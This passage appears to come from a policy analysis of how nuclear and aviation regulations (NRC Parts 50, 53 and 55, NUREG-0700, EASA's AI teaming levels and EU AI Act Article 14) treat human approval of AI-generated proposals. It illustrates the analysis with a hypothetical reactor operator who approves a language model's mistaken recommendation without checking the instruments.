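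More changes are pending. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would already amend Part 53, and the commission plans to finish it in February 2027. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that a September proposal would make the licensing of control room staff more flexible. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 50 and Part 55, which governs operators' licences, among the parts it affects. The conditions in 50.54 could therefore change after the planned completion date of 31 March 2027.

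### Guidance for designers

The commission's staff use a guidance document, NUREG-0700, to review control room designs. For computerised procedures, it recommends that operators be able to verify the software's assessment of the plant and override it. This is close to what a good approval screen needs. But the guidance isn't binding in the way a regulation is, and it concerns what the design lets operators do, so a plant can follow it fully even if its crew never verifies or overrides the software's assessment.

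In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has, and it treats human factors as part of the design. The paper creates no duties for the person who approves an action. Autonomy is also an incomplete guide to risk if a system counts as less autonomous merely because someone presses a button before it acts.

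*Me, Myself, and AI*, a session at the NRC's 2026 conference, had speakers from the commission, Idaho National Laboratory, Norway's Institute for Energy Technology and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. Its abstract described the human in the loop as "being reimagined". Bye's talk, which included the nested control loops described earlier, was subtitled *How Human-in-the-Loop Enables Faster Deployment*. Including a human approver may well make a new system easier to introduce, which gives companies a reason to include one even if that person catches few errors. Regulators should therefore also ask what share of errors the approver catches.

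### Aviation's levels of teaming

EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. At level 1, the system assists a person by improving the information they receive or supporting a decision. At level 2, called teaming, the system either cooperates by carrying out tasks that a person assigns and supervises, or collaborates by working towards a shared goal and adjusting its approach along the way. At level 3, automation is more advanced and people have a much smaller role.

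An assistant that recommends a diversion airport and leaves the pilot to enter the route would probably be at level 1. If it also enters the route after the pilot approves, it looks more like level 2. The levels help decide how much assurance the software needs, but the pilot needs the same evidence in both cases to judge whether the airport is a good choice. It may also be easier to approve a route carelessly than to enter one carelessly by hand.

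In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it took comments until February 2026. The specifications cover human factors as well as software assurance, and are meant to help aviation meet the aims of the EU's AI Act. The proposal doesn't bind airlines or manufacturers unless EASA adopts it. Even then, training and operating procedures would determine what the pilot is supposed to check, because product specifications mostly determine which checks are possible.

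### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

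Awareness is a modest goal, since even the crews that Skitka had just warned about commission errors followed many of the wrong directives. A provider could arguably meet the awareness part of Article 14 with clear training material and a well-placed warning. The requirement for effective oversight is broader, and a regulator could use it to demand evidence that users catch mistakes, although the article sets no minimum catch rate.

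The Act does require verification for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Because the people check separately, this is closer to independent verification than to a peer check, but like a peer check it happens before anyone acts. Two people could still make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph.

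That rule doesn't apply to reactors or cockpits, and the rest of Article 14 applies to them to different degrees. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so an agent that proposes actions in a European nuclear plant could count as high-risk, particularly if its failure might endanger people. The provider might argue that the agent isn't a safety component, or that it only prepares information for a human decision, which can be grounds for an exemption. The second argument is more plausible for a tool that finds documents than for one that recommends moving control rods.

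The EU AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. It requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Pilots therefore won't usually have duties directly under the Act.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

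### Approving without opening a reading

Suppose an American reactor is running at full power when one neutron detector begins to read 4 percentage points low. A language model writes: "Reactor power has fallen to 96 percent. Recommend withdrawing control rods and opening the turbine's steam valves to restore full power." The licensed operator at the controls reads the summary and presses "approve" without checking any readings. The operator could have called up the other detectors, which all show 100 percent.

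The table shows how each rule would apply to this approval. A real plant would come under either Part 50 or Part 53, and the AI Act would apply only if the plant were in Europe and its duties under the Act had taken effect.

| Rule | What it requires | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| 50.54(i), for the control rods | A licensed person manipulates the controls | Yes, if approving counts as manipulating |
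| 50.54(j), for the steam valves | A licensed operator's knowledge and consent | Consent yes, knowledge arguable |
| 50.54(k) and (m) | Licensed people present in sufficient numbers | Yes, with a full crew |
| Part 53, for the steam valves | A licensed person monitors plant conditions | Arguably not, if everyone reads only the summary |
| Part 53, on displays | Key parameters available to the operator | Yes |
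| NUREG-0700 | The operator can verify and override the software | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system enables effective oversight | Arguable, and depends on the design |

However, the operator has probably broken the plant's own procedures by changing power without the supervisor's approval and a second operator's agreement. American plants' licences generally require crews to follow their written procedures, so breaking them can breach the licence. But if the supervisor and the second operator read the same summary as the operator, all three can agree without noticing the faulty detector.

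Alarm procedures offer better protection, because they require the crew to check redundant instruments when an unexpected alarm arrives. A generated summary may not count as an alarm, so a plant that replaces some of its alarm tiles with summaries without rewriting the procedures could accidentally remove its operators' strictest verification duty. A simple remedy is to require the same instrument check before anyone approves a generated proposal.

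A national regulation could impose that duty on every plant, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing it. They could tell from a log whether the operator opened the other detectors' readings, but not whether the operator took them in. A regulator might do better to require plants to test crews with wrong proposals in a simulator and report how many the crews stop. Crews would probably do somewhat better in these tests than in real operation, but a plant whose crews did badly even in a simulator would have no good argument for relying on their approval.
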